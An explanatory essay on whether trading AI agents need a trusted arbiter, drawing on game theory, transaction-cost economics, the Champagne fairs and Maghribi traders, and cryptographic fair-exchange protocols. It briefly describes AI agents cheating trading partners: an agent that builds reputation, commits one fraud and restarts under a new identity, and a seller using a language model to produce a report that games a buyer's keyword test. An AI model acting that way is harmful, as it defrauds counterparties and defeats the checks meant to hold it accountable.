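# Will Populations of Interacting AI Agents Need a Trusted Central Arbiter?

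## What an arbiter does when two AI agents trade

An AI agent is a software system that plans and carries out tasks for a person or organisation, its principal, without asking for approval at every step. Consumers can already subscribe to OpenAI's Dots, agents that browse the web, send emails and make purchases through the accounts a user lets them access. Dots have been included in a $20 monthly plan since December 2026, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*.

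An agent that orders groceries from a shop's website deals with a company that has an address and a complaints department. When the other side is also an agent, it is less clear where to take a complaint. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in which agents traded employees' belongings for a week and closed 186 deals without a person approving any of them. Those employees were colleagues in one office, so agents acting for strangers would need some other reason to trust each other.

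Human traders mostly rely on a third party, such as a marketplace, a card company or a court, for the trust they need to trade. An arbiter is a third party whose decision on a dispute or an allocation binds the agents involved. The broader term "trusted third party" covers anyone outside an exchange whom both sides must rely on to act honestly. People who design markets for AI agents disagree about whether a few central institutions will come to do this work or whether agents can rely on shared technical rules that no single party controls.

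### A trade both sides want and neither makes

Suppose a buyer's agent wants a dataset that is worth 10 to its principal. The price is 6, and supplying the data costs the seller 4. If both keep the bargain, the buyer gains 4 and the seller gains 2. But the seller could take the money and send nothing, or the buyer could take the data and not pay.

| | Seller delivers | Seller does not deliver |
|---|---|---|
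| Buyer pays | Buyer 4, seller 2 | Buyer −6, seller 6 |
| Buyer does not pay | Buyer 10, seller −4 | Buyer 0, seller 0 |

If the seller delivers, the buyer gets 10 by not paying and 4 by paying. If the seller does not deliver, the buyer gets 0 by not paying and −6 by paying. Not paying is better by 6 either way. The seller likewise saves 4 by withholding the data, whatever the buyer does. So two agents that look after their own principals and will never meet again both hold back, and nobody gets the 6 of value that the trade would have created. Game theorists call this a social dilemma because each party gains by not cooperating, yet all are better off if everyone cooperates. No trade is the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

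Taking turns does not help. If the buyer pays first, the seller gets 6 by not delivering and only 2 by delivering. If the seller delivers first, the buyer gets 10 by not paying and only 4 by paying. Either agent can work this out and will refuse to go first. For digital goods, cryptographers have proved that two agents cannot guarantee a fair swap just by exchanging messages with each other. Negotiating a different price does not help either, because at any price between 4 and 10 the buyer still saves the whole price by not paying and the seller still saves 4 by not delivering.

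An arbiter can make cheating unprofitable. Suppose it catches half of all cheats and makes each one it catches pay a penalty. The seller gains an extra 4 by cheating an honest partner, so its penalty must exceed 8 to deter it. The buyer gains an extra 6, so its penalty must exceed 12. If the arbiter caught every cheat, the penalties would only have to exceed 4 and 6. The trade creates only 6 of value, so if the arbiter costs more than that, the two principals do better not to trade.

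### Six tasks, and six questions about who does them

"Arbiter" is a single word for several jobs. Rescuing the dataset trade takes six of them:

1. Identifying the parties: whose agent is selling, and has it cheated before?
2. Matching them: which seller does the buyer find, and who gets the data if several buyers want an exclusive licence?
3. Holding funds, so that the 6 leaves the buyer's hands before delivery but does not reach the seller until afterwards. Money that a third party or a program holds until agreed conditions are met is in escrow.
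4. Verifying the work: did the file arrive, and does it contain what the seller promised?
5. Judging disputes when the two sides give different answers to that question.
6. Enforcing the judgment, by moving the money or by making the loser pay in some other way.

A task is centralized if one identifiable body performs it and can refuse, alter or observe it, and decentralized if many parties perform it under shared rules and none can change the result alone. Decentralized versions usually run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and releases them according to its code. A stake is a deposit that a participant loses if others judge that it has misbehaved.

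| Task | A centralized version | A decentralized version |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying | A platform opens accounts against a bank card or company papers | Agents enter themselves in a public registry on a blockchain |
| Matching | A marketplace ranks the sellers | Agents run an auction under a shared protocol |
| Holding funds | An escrow company keeps the money | A smart contract keeps it |
| Verifying | The marketplace's staff inspect the data | Several independent evaluators check it and the majority counts |
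| Judging | An arbitration body rules | Jurors drawn at random vote |
| Enforcing | The platform freezes the loser's account | A smart contract takes the loser's stake |

A market can centralize some of an arbiter's functions and decentralize others. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes how developers have built these functions separately. The x402 protocol, released in May 2025, lets software pay for data or computing over the web. ERC-8004, a standard that its designers proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in August 2025, adds registries for identity, reputation and validation but does not handle payment. ERC-8183, which followed in February 2026, holds a client's payment in escrow on the blockchain until an evaluator decides whether to release or refund it. If one company were the evaluator for every job, verification would be as centralized as on any shopping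 platform, even though a decentralized program held the money.

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists protocols for reaching a resource, for paying, and for checking identity and past conduct. It marks the question of who gets a resource that many agents want as "Not yet answered". Designers also tend to leave open the task of judging. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose rollbacks, which undo what an agent has done, but they treat the conditions for using one as a separate question, so somebody else has to make the judgment that a rollback enforces.

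The label "decentralized" is a poor guide to who controls a trade. Many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only", according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), so it helps to ask who could refuse to carry out each task or change its outcome. The answers also determine who can monitor agents and who gains power from doing so.

### Which costs fall and which may not

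The economics of arbiters goes back to 1937, when Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets are efficient. As *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) summarises it, his answer was that using a market has costs, which economists call transaction costs. People form a firm when coordinating through the market costs more than coordinating inside an organisation, and the firm stops growing where the two costs are equal at the margin. Oliver Williamson, who developed the theory from the 1970s on, stressed opportunism: some trading partners will exploit any opening, and it is hard to tell in advance which ones, so traders pay for safeguards.

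The dataset buyer faces Coase's choice between making and buying. If no affordable arbiter exists and collecting the data in-house costs 8, the principal will collect the data itself and gain 2 instead of the 4 it would have gained from the trade. A market without arbiters therefore favours organisations large enough to make things for themselves.

Contracts are of limited help because they are incomplete. Nobody can write down in advance what should happen in every case. Suppose a contract calls for 10,000 customer records, and the seller delivers 10,000, of which 400 are duplicates and a third are five years old. If the contract doesn't mention duplicates or age, it doesn't settle whether this is a breach. In 1986, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart based a theory of ownership on this incompleteness, defining the owner of an asset as whoever gets to decide what the contract leaves open. Someone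 also has to decide whether the dataset is acceptable, which can't be done by a program that only counts rows.

When AI agents trade, both their contract and the specification of each agent's goals have gaps. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares a developer's specification of an agent's goals to an incomplete contract because neither covers every case. The buyer's agent may have followed its instructions and still bought something its principal had no use for. A dispute over the data can then become a dispute over whether the agent should have bought them at all.

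*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents will greatly reduce transaction costs. People do most of the work of learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance, and an agent may be able to do all of it for very little money. It can ask many sellers for quotes at once. Because its time is less scarce than a person's, it can also keep dozens of negotiations open and start them far in advance. The paper gives the example of bargaining in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027.

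This is persuasive for search and haggling, and the agents in Anthropic's trial haggled in ordinary language with no set procedure. Dividing the gains may still be awkward, since any price between 4 and 10 leaves both sides of the dataset trade better off. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), which tests agents that write their own agreements, identifies dividing costs and rewards as one of the obstacles to cooperation.

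Shahidi and colleagues go further and expect the costs of enforcing commitments and verifying identity to collapse as well. That is harder to accept, partly for reasons they give themselves. They warn that agents make it harder to detect Sybil attacks, in which one party creates many false identities to gain votes, ratings or influence. They also describe liability for an agent's mistakes as contested.

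Verification also looks likely to remain difficult. Software can check in seconds that a file has 10,000 rows in the right format, but checking whether the customer in row 212 exists requires information from outside the file. A smart contract can get that information only through an oracle, a source that feeds it outside data. As Allen and colleagues explain, an oracle can show that data came from a particular website, but not that the website is right. Coordinating through software also adds costs of its own, and *The Agentic Economy* (2026) lists model error, protocol failure, gaps in audit records and the burden of human override among them.

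Cheap bargaining could even raise the total cost of settling disputes. If agents make a hundred times as many deals and one in fifty still goes wrong, there will be a hundred times as many disputes to settle.

### How AI agents differ from human traders

Most of the safeguards that human traders rely on assume that a cheat has something to lose and will still be around to lose it. An AI agent is software, which its operator can copy, delete and rename at almost no cost. Gatta and colleagues model an agent that builds a good reputation, uses it to commit one profitable fraud, and starts again under a new name. In the dataset example, honest selling earns 2 a round, and cheating earns 6 minus the cost of a new identity. As a rough threshold, cheating earns more in every round if a new identity costs less than 4 and buyers treat newcomers like everyone else.

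Buyers would presumably treat newcomers worse than everyone else. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, found that a good deal of cooperation can survive under a convention where newcomers accept poor treatment from established players, though this convention penalizes honest newcomers as well as frauds.

The alternative is to make new names harder to get. Platforms ask for verified bank cards or business credentials and keep transaction histories, though Shahidi and colleagues point out that a banned user can often open another account. A market with no platform can require a stake. This raises the cost of cheating, but Gatta and colleagues note that it can also raise the cost of honest work, because honest agents have to tie up money as well. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers a milder rule, under which operators who have already been sanctioned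 may launch new agents only on probation.

Nobody can take an agent to court either, because "AI agents are not legal entities", as Chan and colleagues put it. Firms register with a state so that they can sue and be sued, but Hadfield and Koh observe that no such register exists for agents. A judgment against the dataset seller's agent would bind nobody unless someone had linked that agent to a person or a company. Chan and colleagues propose making this link, much as a licence plate links a car to its owner. The identity of the person or company could be hidden from the public and available only to authorised parties, for instance when a victim takes legal action.

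Even when an agent is tied to a person, courts seldom hold people liable for what they could not foresee. A principal who told an agent to make a million dollars may not have foreseen that it would sell a fraudulent dataset. Hadfield and Koh therefore also discuss giving agents legal personhood and assets of their own that a court could seize. If an agent has no known principal and no deposit, its victim has little recourse, and even less if the payment was in cryptocurrency, where people can open accounts without identification and nobody can reverse a transfer.

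Speed is another problem. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) argues that real-time human oversight will often be impossible because AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant. It cites the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading programs are thought to have set off a sudden market collapse. Hadfield and Koh put the losses at about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. A human judge who takes a week over the dataset is little use if the seller's agent has played the same trick on a thousand buyers by evening, collected 6,000 and deleted itself. Protection against that has to be in place before the trade, in the form of escrow, a stake or a cap on what an unknown agent may handle. Another option is to let software give the first ruling and keep human judges for appeals, but then model errors could affect the rulings too.

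## Medieval merchants: private judges at the Champagne fairs and reputation among the Maghribi traders

Medieval merchants also had to trade with strangers who could cheat them and disappear. For much of the thirteenth century, the main international market in Europe was a yearly cycle of six fairs in the county of Champagne, in what is now north-eastern France. Flemish merchants sold cloth there and Italians sold spices. Merchants sometimes brought only samples and promised to deliver the rest later. If the goods were poor, the seller might already be on the way home to Genoa, where no judge in Champagne could arrest him.

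*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) presents a model in which a judge with no police keeps merchants at the Champagne fairs honest. Avner Greif described how the Maghribi traders managed without a judge. Both accounts became standard examples of trade without state enforcement, but historians have since disputed them.

### A judge without a police force

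In the model, each deal is a social dilemma like the dataset trade. Each cell gives the trader's payoff and then the partner's, as multiples of the profit from an honest deal.

| | Partner is honest | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Trader is honest | 1, 1 | −β, α |
| Trader cheats | α, −β | 0, 0 |

A trader earns more by cheating an honest partner than by dealing honestly (α is above 1), but the victim loses more than the cheat gains. The dataset seller earned 2 by dealing honestly and 6 by cheating, and lost 4 when cheated. Dividing by the honest payoff of 2 gives an α of 3 and a β of 2.

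Two traders who meet repeatedly can keep each other honest by threatening to retaliate. Milgrom and colleagues prove that this also works when partners change every round, as long as everyone knows how everyone else behaved in the last one. The cheater's next partner, rather than the victim, then carries out the punishment. The traders must also care enough about the future, which economists measure with a discount factor, δ. If δ is 0.8, a profit of 1 in the next round is worth 0.8 now. With the dataset seller's figures, honesty holds if δ is at least two thirds.

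The model then takes this knowledge away. Traders stand in two endless lines that move past each other, so nobody meets the same partner twice and no news of a trader's conduct reaches later partners. Now cheating every time is the only equilibrium. A judge restores honesty through six steps:

1. Before a deal, each trader may pay a fee, Q, to ask the judge whether the partner has an unpaid judgment on record.
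2. The two trade, and each is honest or cheats.
3. A victim may appeal to the judge at a cost of C, but only after paying for the query in step 1.
4. The judge establishes what happened and awards damages, J, to an honest victim.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. Paying costs the cheat f(J), which is at least J, because some value may be lost when wealth changes hands.
6. If the cheat refuses, the judge records the unpaid judgment permanently.

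Traders refuse to deal with anyone who has an unpaid judgment or who did not query the judge. A cheat who does not pay therefore never trades again, even though the judge only answers questions.

Honesty is an equilibrium if three things hold. The damages must cost the cheat at least as much as cheating gained, so f(J) must be at least α − 1. They must also cover the victim's cost of appealing, so J must be at least C. But they can't be so large that the cheat would sooner give up trading than pay. Each future round is worth 1 − Q, and all of them together are worth δ(1 − Q)/(1 − δ) today. The full condition is:

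δ(1 − Q)/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of α − 1 and f(C)

One of the paper's numerical cases sets α at 3, the same temptation as in the dataset trade. The query fee is 0.5, an appeal costs 1, half of any wealth is lost in transfer, and δ is 0.8. Cheating brings an extra 2, but the judge awards damages of 1, which cost the cheat 2 because of the transfer loss, so cheating gains nothing. The victim spends 1 on the appeal and gets 1 back, just enough to justify appealing. The cheat's future trade is worth 0.5 a round, or 2 in total, which equals the cost of paying the damages, so the cheat would gain nothing by leaving. All three requirements are only just met, and a higher δ would give some slack.

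The judge succeeds without force by collecting information in one place. Without the judge, traders would have to find and question each partner's earlier partners. They would also be tempted to skip this, since checking a record mostly protects other people by making cheating less profitable. Because only traders who have queried the judge can appeal, each has a selfish reason to check.

Nobody cheats in equilibrium, so nobody pays for appeals or damages, but everyone pays for queries, and in the example the fees take half the profit from trade. The model also assumes that the judge always discovers the truth, so it leaves out the hardest part of the dataset dispute, which was deciding whether 400 duplicate records were a breach.

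### When the judge wants a bribe

A judge who can end a trader's career with one false report can use that power to extort bribes. Milgrom and colleagues consider a judge who threatens to report an unpaid judgment against a trader with a clean record unless the trader pays a bribe. They assume that the judge will carry out the threat and that the victim can't warn anyone else.

Honesty is still possible if traders expect that anyone who pays a bribe once will have to pay again in every later round. A trader who refuses misses one round and then trades normally, while one who pays expects no further profit and so might as well cheat that day's partner and ignore the judgment, earning α − Q less the bribe. Traders will refuse to pay even a tiny bribe if α − Q is no more than the value of future trade, δ(1 − Q)/(1 − δ). The judge then gains nothing from the threat and loses the query fee while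 the trader stays away.

The example fails this test because a trader who pays a very small bribe and then cheats earns almost 2.5, while future trade is worth only 2. For traders to refuse every bribe, the discount factor has to rise from 0.8 to about 0.83. The paper lists three sets of figures that work with an honest judge. All three fail this stricter test, though each would pass with a somewhat higher discount factor.

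Bribes are harder to stop when both the trader and the judge want them. A trader with an unpaid judgment could pay the judge to hide it, then cheat the next partner and share the proceeds with the judge. Milgrom and colleagues call this the most difficult problem and do not solve it.

Competition between judges might help, but the model has only one judge, and they give a reason to expect few. A record is more useful when it covers more traders. A small fair competing with Champagne would have attracted merchants who came to cheat once and then went back to Champagne, where their records were clean. Reputation systems therefore tend to favour whoever already keeps the largest record, and that body decides who can trade, even without police.

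### The Maghribi traders, who shunned cheats without a judge

The Maghribis were Jewish merchants from the western Muslim world who traded across the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Historians know them mainly from papers in the Cairo Geniza, a synagogue storeroom for discarded writings. A merchant in Old Cairo might send goods to an agent in Palermo. The agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference.

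In *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, Greif (1993) attributed the agents' honesty to a coalition. Two of his critics, Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), quote his 1989 description of its rules in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*. Members hired only other members as agents, and none would hire an agent who had cheated any member. If a known cheat traded on his own account, other agents could cheat him without harming their own reputations.

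Greif argues that even a merchant whom the agent never cheated has a reason to join the boycott, because a cheat whom everyone else avoids must be paid more to stay honest. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent could steal 10 in any year and never work again, values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's, and has a one-in-ten chance each year of losing his post through no fault of his own. If he has a good name, he finds another post at once, so honest work is worth ten times his yearly wage, and a wage of 1 is enough to keep him honest. A known cheat would not find another post, so the same job is worth only about 5.3 times the wage to him, and his employer would have to pay 1.9. Merchants therefore avoid him to save money, without needing to meet or be ordered to do so.

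This works only if merchants expect each other to join in. If they expect only the victim to react, a cheat can find other work as easily as anyone and is no more expensive to hire. Greif calls the first expectation collectivist and the second individualistic, and argues that the merchants of Genoa held individualistic beliefs and relied more on courts.

The coalition also has to be fairly closed, because an outsider who expects no further work from the members has less to lose by cheating one of them. Members must have stable identities, which the Maghribis had through their families, home towns and distinctive names. News of cheating must also reach the other members before one of them hires the cheat.

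Some letters fit this picture well. Samḥūn ben Da'ud, a Tunisian trader, complained that his reputation was being ruined. According to Reason's *Trading on Reputation*, an associate had failed to pay two of Samḥūn's creditors, who then wrote to people around the Mediterranean condemning Samḥūn. Greif's *The Maghribi traders* (2012) discusses Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. Abūn complained that a former business associate was ashamed to receive his letters.

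### Courts in Champagne and Cairo

Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie, economists at Cambridge, dispute both accounts. Their paper *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (2011) finds no private judges at the fairs. The fair-wardens, whom economists had taken for private judges, were officials of the counts of Champagne and first appear in the records in 1174. By the 1260s they could confiscate goods, impose fines and jail people. Merchants could also use town courts, church courts and the counts' higher courts, and the courts competed for their business. Kadens's *The Medieval Law Merchant* calls the idea that merchants had their own body of law a myth and argues that they had little need for a specialized law.

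The wardens still had to deal with debtors who had gone home. After about 1260 they wrote to the local authorities wherever a debtor was staying and threatened to ban their merchants from the fairs. In 1299–1300 they pursued a Florentine in London. When the mayor found that the Florentine owed nothing, the wardens threatened London's merchants because London's courts had refused to act. Such threats did not always work. The Florentine authorities once replied that they were too busy to deal with an unpaid debt.

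Edwards and Ogilvie find only two mentions of such bans before 1260, neither over an ordinary merchant's debt. They suggest that merchants paid in those decades because a defaulter could escape the courts only by staying away from the fairs for good, which would have cost most merchants more than they owed. This is very close to the model's condition that future trade must be worth more than the damages. But in the model the defaulter loses that trade because other merchants refuse to deal with him, whereas in Champagne he stayed away because an official could seize his goods.

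The dispute over the Maghribis is less one-sided. In their 2008 draft, Edwards and Ogilvie describe merchants who registered partnerships in court, sued each other before Jewish judges and sometimes turned to Muslim ones. They also doubt that news travelled fast enough for a boycott. For example, two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after his death. Accusations were often contested, and a merchant could profit from a false one if the accused agent had to pay compensation to regain his good name.

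Greif replies that a merchant only had to be able to ask about an agent before hiring him, not hear of every fraud. He also defends the claim that the group was fairly closed. Edwards and Ogilvie give at most ten examples of Muslim partners and agents, in sources that mention at least 550 of the Maghribis' associates. In Genoa between 1155 and 1164, by contrast, outsiders sent or carried at least 18 percent of the value that went abroad through agents.

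Greif never denied that the Maghribis used courts, but he doubts that courts could control an agent overseas. In his critics' sources, he counts only four disputes between merchants and agents in Jewish courts. His first rebuttal, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008), reports that less than one percent of the documents' content concerns legal activity. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an effective threat of a lawsuit leaves few lawsuits to write about, just as an effective threat of a boycott leaves few boycotts.

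The two sides have moved closer. Greif, in *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, points out that Edwards and Ogilvie first called the legal system the main means of enforcement and later said that the evidence was too thin to judge its relative importance. In the journal version of their paper, *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital* (2011), they accept that a network of trusted associates helped to enforce agreements, but say it was not exclusive and had no clear membership. Greif thinks this is his own view in different words. They still disagree about how far the Maghribis differed from European merchants.

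A case from around 1040 suggests why courts and reputation are hard to separate. Ya'qūb, a merchant in Old Cairo, accused his agent Yaḥyā in Tunisia of keeping the money from a sale. Ya'qūb went to court several times without success and threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what Yaḥyā had done. When a power of attorney reached Tunisia, people turned against Yaḥyā, and those who owed him money withheld it. Greif takes the episode as proof of the power of reputation, but Edwards and Ogilvie think the document concerned a different matter. If Greif has the facts right, a legal document set off the boycott, and Yaḥyā wanted the court to clear his name. That looks more like traders acting on a judge's findings than like a coalition that needs no judge.

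### What the models are worth without the history

Whatever happened in Champagne, the mathematics shows that traders can stay honest without anyone using force, provided the conditions hold. But the best-known evidence that large markets of strangers have actually worked this way does not hold up, because in Champagne, at least, the courts that kept merchants honest could also jail them.

These conditions can still be used to judge newer markets, and software should make some of them easier to meet. If a query costs 0.01 instead of 0.5, future trade in the numerical example is worth almost 4 instead of 2, so traders can resist a much larger temptation to cheat. News that took months to cross the Mediterranean can now reach every trader in seconds, though false accusations spread just as fast.

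Both models are weakest on identity, because they assume a cheat cannot come back under a new name, and an AI agent easily can. A trader who could get a new name for less than the damages would never pay a judgment, so open registries for AI agents need some safeguard against cheap new names. Experiments are needed to show whether language models respond to reputation as these calculations predict.

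The Champagne fairs also show that an arbiter can turn on its users. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that the counts treated all merchants alike to protect their large income from the fairs, much as query fees restrain the judge in the model. The French king took over Champagne in 1285 and had other priorities, including a war with Flanders. His officials arrested Italian merchants in 1291 and made them pay for their release. In January 1297 they arrested the Flemish merchants at the fair of Lagny and sold their goods. Tax revenue from five of the fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 two or three years later and 1,760 by about 1310. The merchants were able to leave, and much of their trade moved to Bruges.

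## Why two strangers cannot swap digital goods fairly without a third party

Medieval traders used courts and boycotts to punish cheats after the fact. Cryptographers have looked for a way to swap goods in which cheating gains nothing, so that neither side needs to care who the other is or whether they will meet again. If two agents could do this just by exchanging messages, they could trade a dataset for money without an arbiter. They can get close, but a perfectly fair swap is impossible this way.

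An exchange is fair if, at the end, either both parties have what they wanted or neither does. Torabi Dashti and Mauw's *Fair Exchange* also requires that an honest party be able to end the exchange without the other's help. In the paper's example, a seller signs a letter promising a property to the buyer once the buyer countersigns, which commits the buyer to pay. Neither side can get something for nothing, but the buyer can take years to decide, and the seller can't sell to anyone else in the meantime.

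### The problem of the last message

Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi argued in 1980 that two parties signing a contract cannot guarantee a fair exchange on their own. Michael Rabin independently reached the same conclusion about swapping secrets in 1981. To apply the argument to the dataset trade, suppose the buyer pays with a digital coin, a string of data that anyone who knows it can spend.

1. The agents send messages in turn and stop after some finite number of them.
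2. At the start, the buyer cannot work out the file and the seller cannot work out the coin. At the end, both can.
3. Each message tells only its recipient something new, so the two agents cannot both reach that point with the same message. One of them gets there first.
4. If that is the buyer, it can stop replying. It then has the file and still has the coin.

Adding more messages only changes when one agent can get the other's item without sending its own. The argument assumes that there is no outsider whom both agents trust, that either agent may break the rules, and that nobody can take an item back. It holds even on a fast network. If both agents promise to send their items at exactly noon, a cheat can send nothing and still receive the other's item.

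Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner found a different obstacle in 1999, which affects even honest agents. They assumed that messages can take any length of time to arrive and that an agent may crash. An agent waiting for a reply then can't tell whether its partner has crashed or is just slow. If it gives up, the partner may already have completed the deal, but if it keeps waiting, it may wait forever. Pagnia and Gärtner proved that two computers that could always swap fairly could use the swap to reach consensus, which means settling on one value. Computer scientists already knew that no protocol can guarantee consensus under these conditions, so none can guarantee a fair swap either.

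### How much more rounds can help

These proofs rule out perfect fairness, but they don't show how large the unfairness has to be. *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) sets a minimum for two parties who toss a coin by exchanging messages, as two agents might do to decide which of them gets an exclusive licence. If the agents could swap secrets fairly, they could each pick heads or tails at random, swap their choices, and award the licence according to whether the choices match. Any limit on how fair a coin toss can be is therefore also a limit on how fair a swap can be.

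In a simple coin toss between two agents, the first agent sends its choice in a sealed form that it can't change later. The second agent replies with its own choice, and the first then opens the seal. But the first agent knows the result before it does so, and can pretend to crash if it has lost. If the second agent then tosses a coin of its own instead, the cheat wins 75% of the time, because it wins half of the original tosses and half of the replacements. The agents could agree that whoever goes silent loses, but that would penalize an honest agent with a bad connection.

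In his proof, Cleve considers the result each party would fall back on if the other went silent. Before the first message, the two fallback results are independent. They have to match by the end, so the match must develop during the exchange, and a cheat can stop when its own fallback has changed but its partner's hasn't. Cleve shows that in any protocol with r rounds, some cheat can shift the probability of a result by at least 1/(8r + 2), assuming that honest parties always agree on the result. With 10 rounds a cheat can win at least 51.2% of the time, and with 100 rounds at least 50.1%.

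*An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* (Moran, Naor and Segev, 2015) describes a protocol whose bias is only about twice this limit when there are many rounds. If the licence is worth 10, a cheat would gain about 0.025 on average from a 100-round toss, which most traders could accept.

Gradual release applies the same idea to goods. The seller could split 10,000 records into 100 batches and charge 0.06 for each, so the buyer risks only 0.06 at a time. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner point out in *Fair Exchange* that this requires parts of nearly equal value, and that smaller parts mean more messages. The final batch is also a problem, because a selfish seller has no reason to send it once the buyer has paid. A buyer who expects this won't pay for that batch, so the seller has no reason to send the one before it either, and so on back to the first. Agents that expect to trade again can avoid this problem,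 but strangers can't count on trading again.

If the goods can't be split, each side can hand over its item in encrypted form and then reveal the key one bit at a time. If one side stops early, both can try to guess the rest. With 40 bits missing, there are about 1.1 trillion possible keys, and a computer that tests a billion a second can try them all in 18 minutes. The side that is one bit behind needs 37 minutes on an equally fast computer. But a cheat with a thousand times the computing power would need about a second, so gradual release favours whoever has more computing power.

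### Calling the third party only when something goes wrong

The simplest reliable method is for both agents to send their items to a trusted third party, which checks them and passes them on. That third party handles every trade, which makes it a bottleneck and an obvious target for attack. It can also see what everyone is buying.

Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, then at IBM's research laboratory near Zurich, designed a protocol for swapping digital signatures that needs the third party only if someone cheats or crashes. Cryptographers call such protocols optimistic. Pagnia and colleagues describe one for buying digital products, which would work like this for the dataset:

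1. The buyer's agent sends an order. The two agents agree on the price, a description of the data and a third party.
2. The seller's agent encrypts the data with a random key. It also encrypts that key so that only the third party can read it, and sends both to the buyer with a signed statement of the deal.
3. The buyer's agent checks the signature and pays.
4. The seller's agent sends the key, and the buyer's agent decrypts the data and checks it against the description.

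If both agents are honest, they never contact the third party. A buyer that leaves after step 2 has only a file it can't read. If the seller takes the money and doesn't send the key, the buyer sends the signed statement and the encrypted key to the third party, which recovers the key for it. If the decrypted data don't match the description, the third party confirms the mismatch and reverses the payment.

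This works only because the third party can either produce the missing item or take back the one the victim gave up. Torabi Dashti and Mauw cite a proof that an optimistic exchange is impossible if the third party can do neither. A card payment can usually be reversed for some weeks, but a cryptocurrency transfer can't, so a buyer who paid in cryptocurrency could recover the key but not the money.

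Schunter (2000) found that such protocols need at least three messages for signing contracts and for certified email if the third party can take part in later disputes over the evidence, and four if it can't. The third party must remember how it settled each dispute, or it might cancel a trade for one side and complete it for the other. It can still cheat by helping one side. In some versions the victim can prove this to a court, which is another third party.

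### A smart contract as the third party

A smart contract can hold the money and release it in return for the key. The seller's agent first computes a hash of the key, a short fingerprint that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, and sends it to the buyer with the encrypted data. The buyer's agent then locks 6 in a smart contract that pays the seller for publishing a key with that hash by noon the next day and otherwise refunds the buyer. The last message now goes to the contract instead of the buyer, so the seller can't be paid without publishing the key on the blockchain, where the buyer can read it.

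But the buyer doesn't know what the key will unlock. The file could be 10,000 rows of gibberish. In 2011 the Bitcoin developer Greg Maxwell proposed that the seller first supply a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that the encrypted file passes the buyer's test without revealing the file. According to Princeton CITP's *Breaking, fixing, and extending zero-knowledge contingent payments* (2017), the idea was only theoretical at the time because nobody could efficiently produce such proofs for arbitrary tests.

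*FairSwap* (Dziembowski, Eckey and Faust, 2018) avoids these proofs by letting the buyer complain afterwards. The seller encrypts the file and the result of every step in the agreed test, and commits to both by putting a single hash on the blockchain. After the buyer deposits the money and the seller publishes the key, the buyer decrypts everything and repeats the test. If the file is wrong, the seller must have given a false result for at least one step. The buyer sends that step to the contract, which recalculates it and refunds the money.

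The seller builds the single hash by hashing each piece of data and then combining the hashes in pairs until one is left, so the contract never has to read the whole file. The buyer can show that a piece belongs to a set of 10,000 by supplying only 14 other hashes. If no valid complaint arrives before a deadline, the contract pays the seller, so the buyer's agent has to check the file promptly and can lose its money if it is offline at the wrong time.

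The contract is itself a third party, so all of this is consistent with the impossibility proofs. Xu (2026) calls this settlement "trustless" in *The Agent Economy*, a proposal for a market in which AI agents own assets and hire each other, but also writes that the agents must trust the contract's code and the blockchain that runs it. A bug in the code could release the money to the wrong party, and so could anyone who has kept the power to change the code or who can delay the buyer's complaint past the deadline.

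Still, this third party doesn't have to be a single institution. Torabi Dashti and Mauw report a 1988 result that a group of computers can carry out a fair exchange with no trusted member, as long as fewer than a third of them misbehave and every pair can communicate reliably. A blockchain relies on a similar assumption about the computers that maintain it. The buyer and seller can therefore use a contract on a blockchain, instead of a central arbiter, to hold the money and enforce the outcome, provided they can tell the contract which outcome to enforce.

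### What code can check

FairSwap protects a buyer only from paying for a file that fails a test both sides agreed on beforehand. For a film or a standard software package, the publisher can post a hash of the correct file, and the test is whether the hashes match. For a new dataset, the hash has to come from the seller, so a match shows that the buyer received the file the seller hashed, but not that the file is any good.

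Besides a matching hash, the buyer can require the data to pass a test that rejects duplicates and old records. But the test, like any contract, will have gaps, and a dishonest seller can invent customers and dates that pass it.

| What the buyer wants | What code can check | What needs judgment or outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A film with a published hash | Whether the file is identical | Very little |
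| The solution to a Sudoku | Whether it follows the rules | Nothing |
| A customer dataset | Rows, format, duplicates | Whether the customers exist and the data are useful |
| The output of a known program | Whether that program produced it | Whether it was the right program to run |
| A market report | Length, keywords, working links | Whether the analysis is sound |

Pagnia and colleagues described this problem long before AI agents could write reports. In one of their examples, a buyer looking for a text on some subject writes a test that searches for certain keywords. A seller who sees the test can pass it by pasting together any text that contains them. The buyer can also cheat by writing a test that secretly sends the buyer a copy of the item and then reports a failure. Both sides therefore need to inspect the test or run it where it can't leak anything. A language model makes the seller's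 trick much easier, because it can produce a fluent report to fit almost any checklist.

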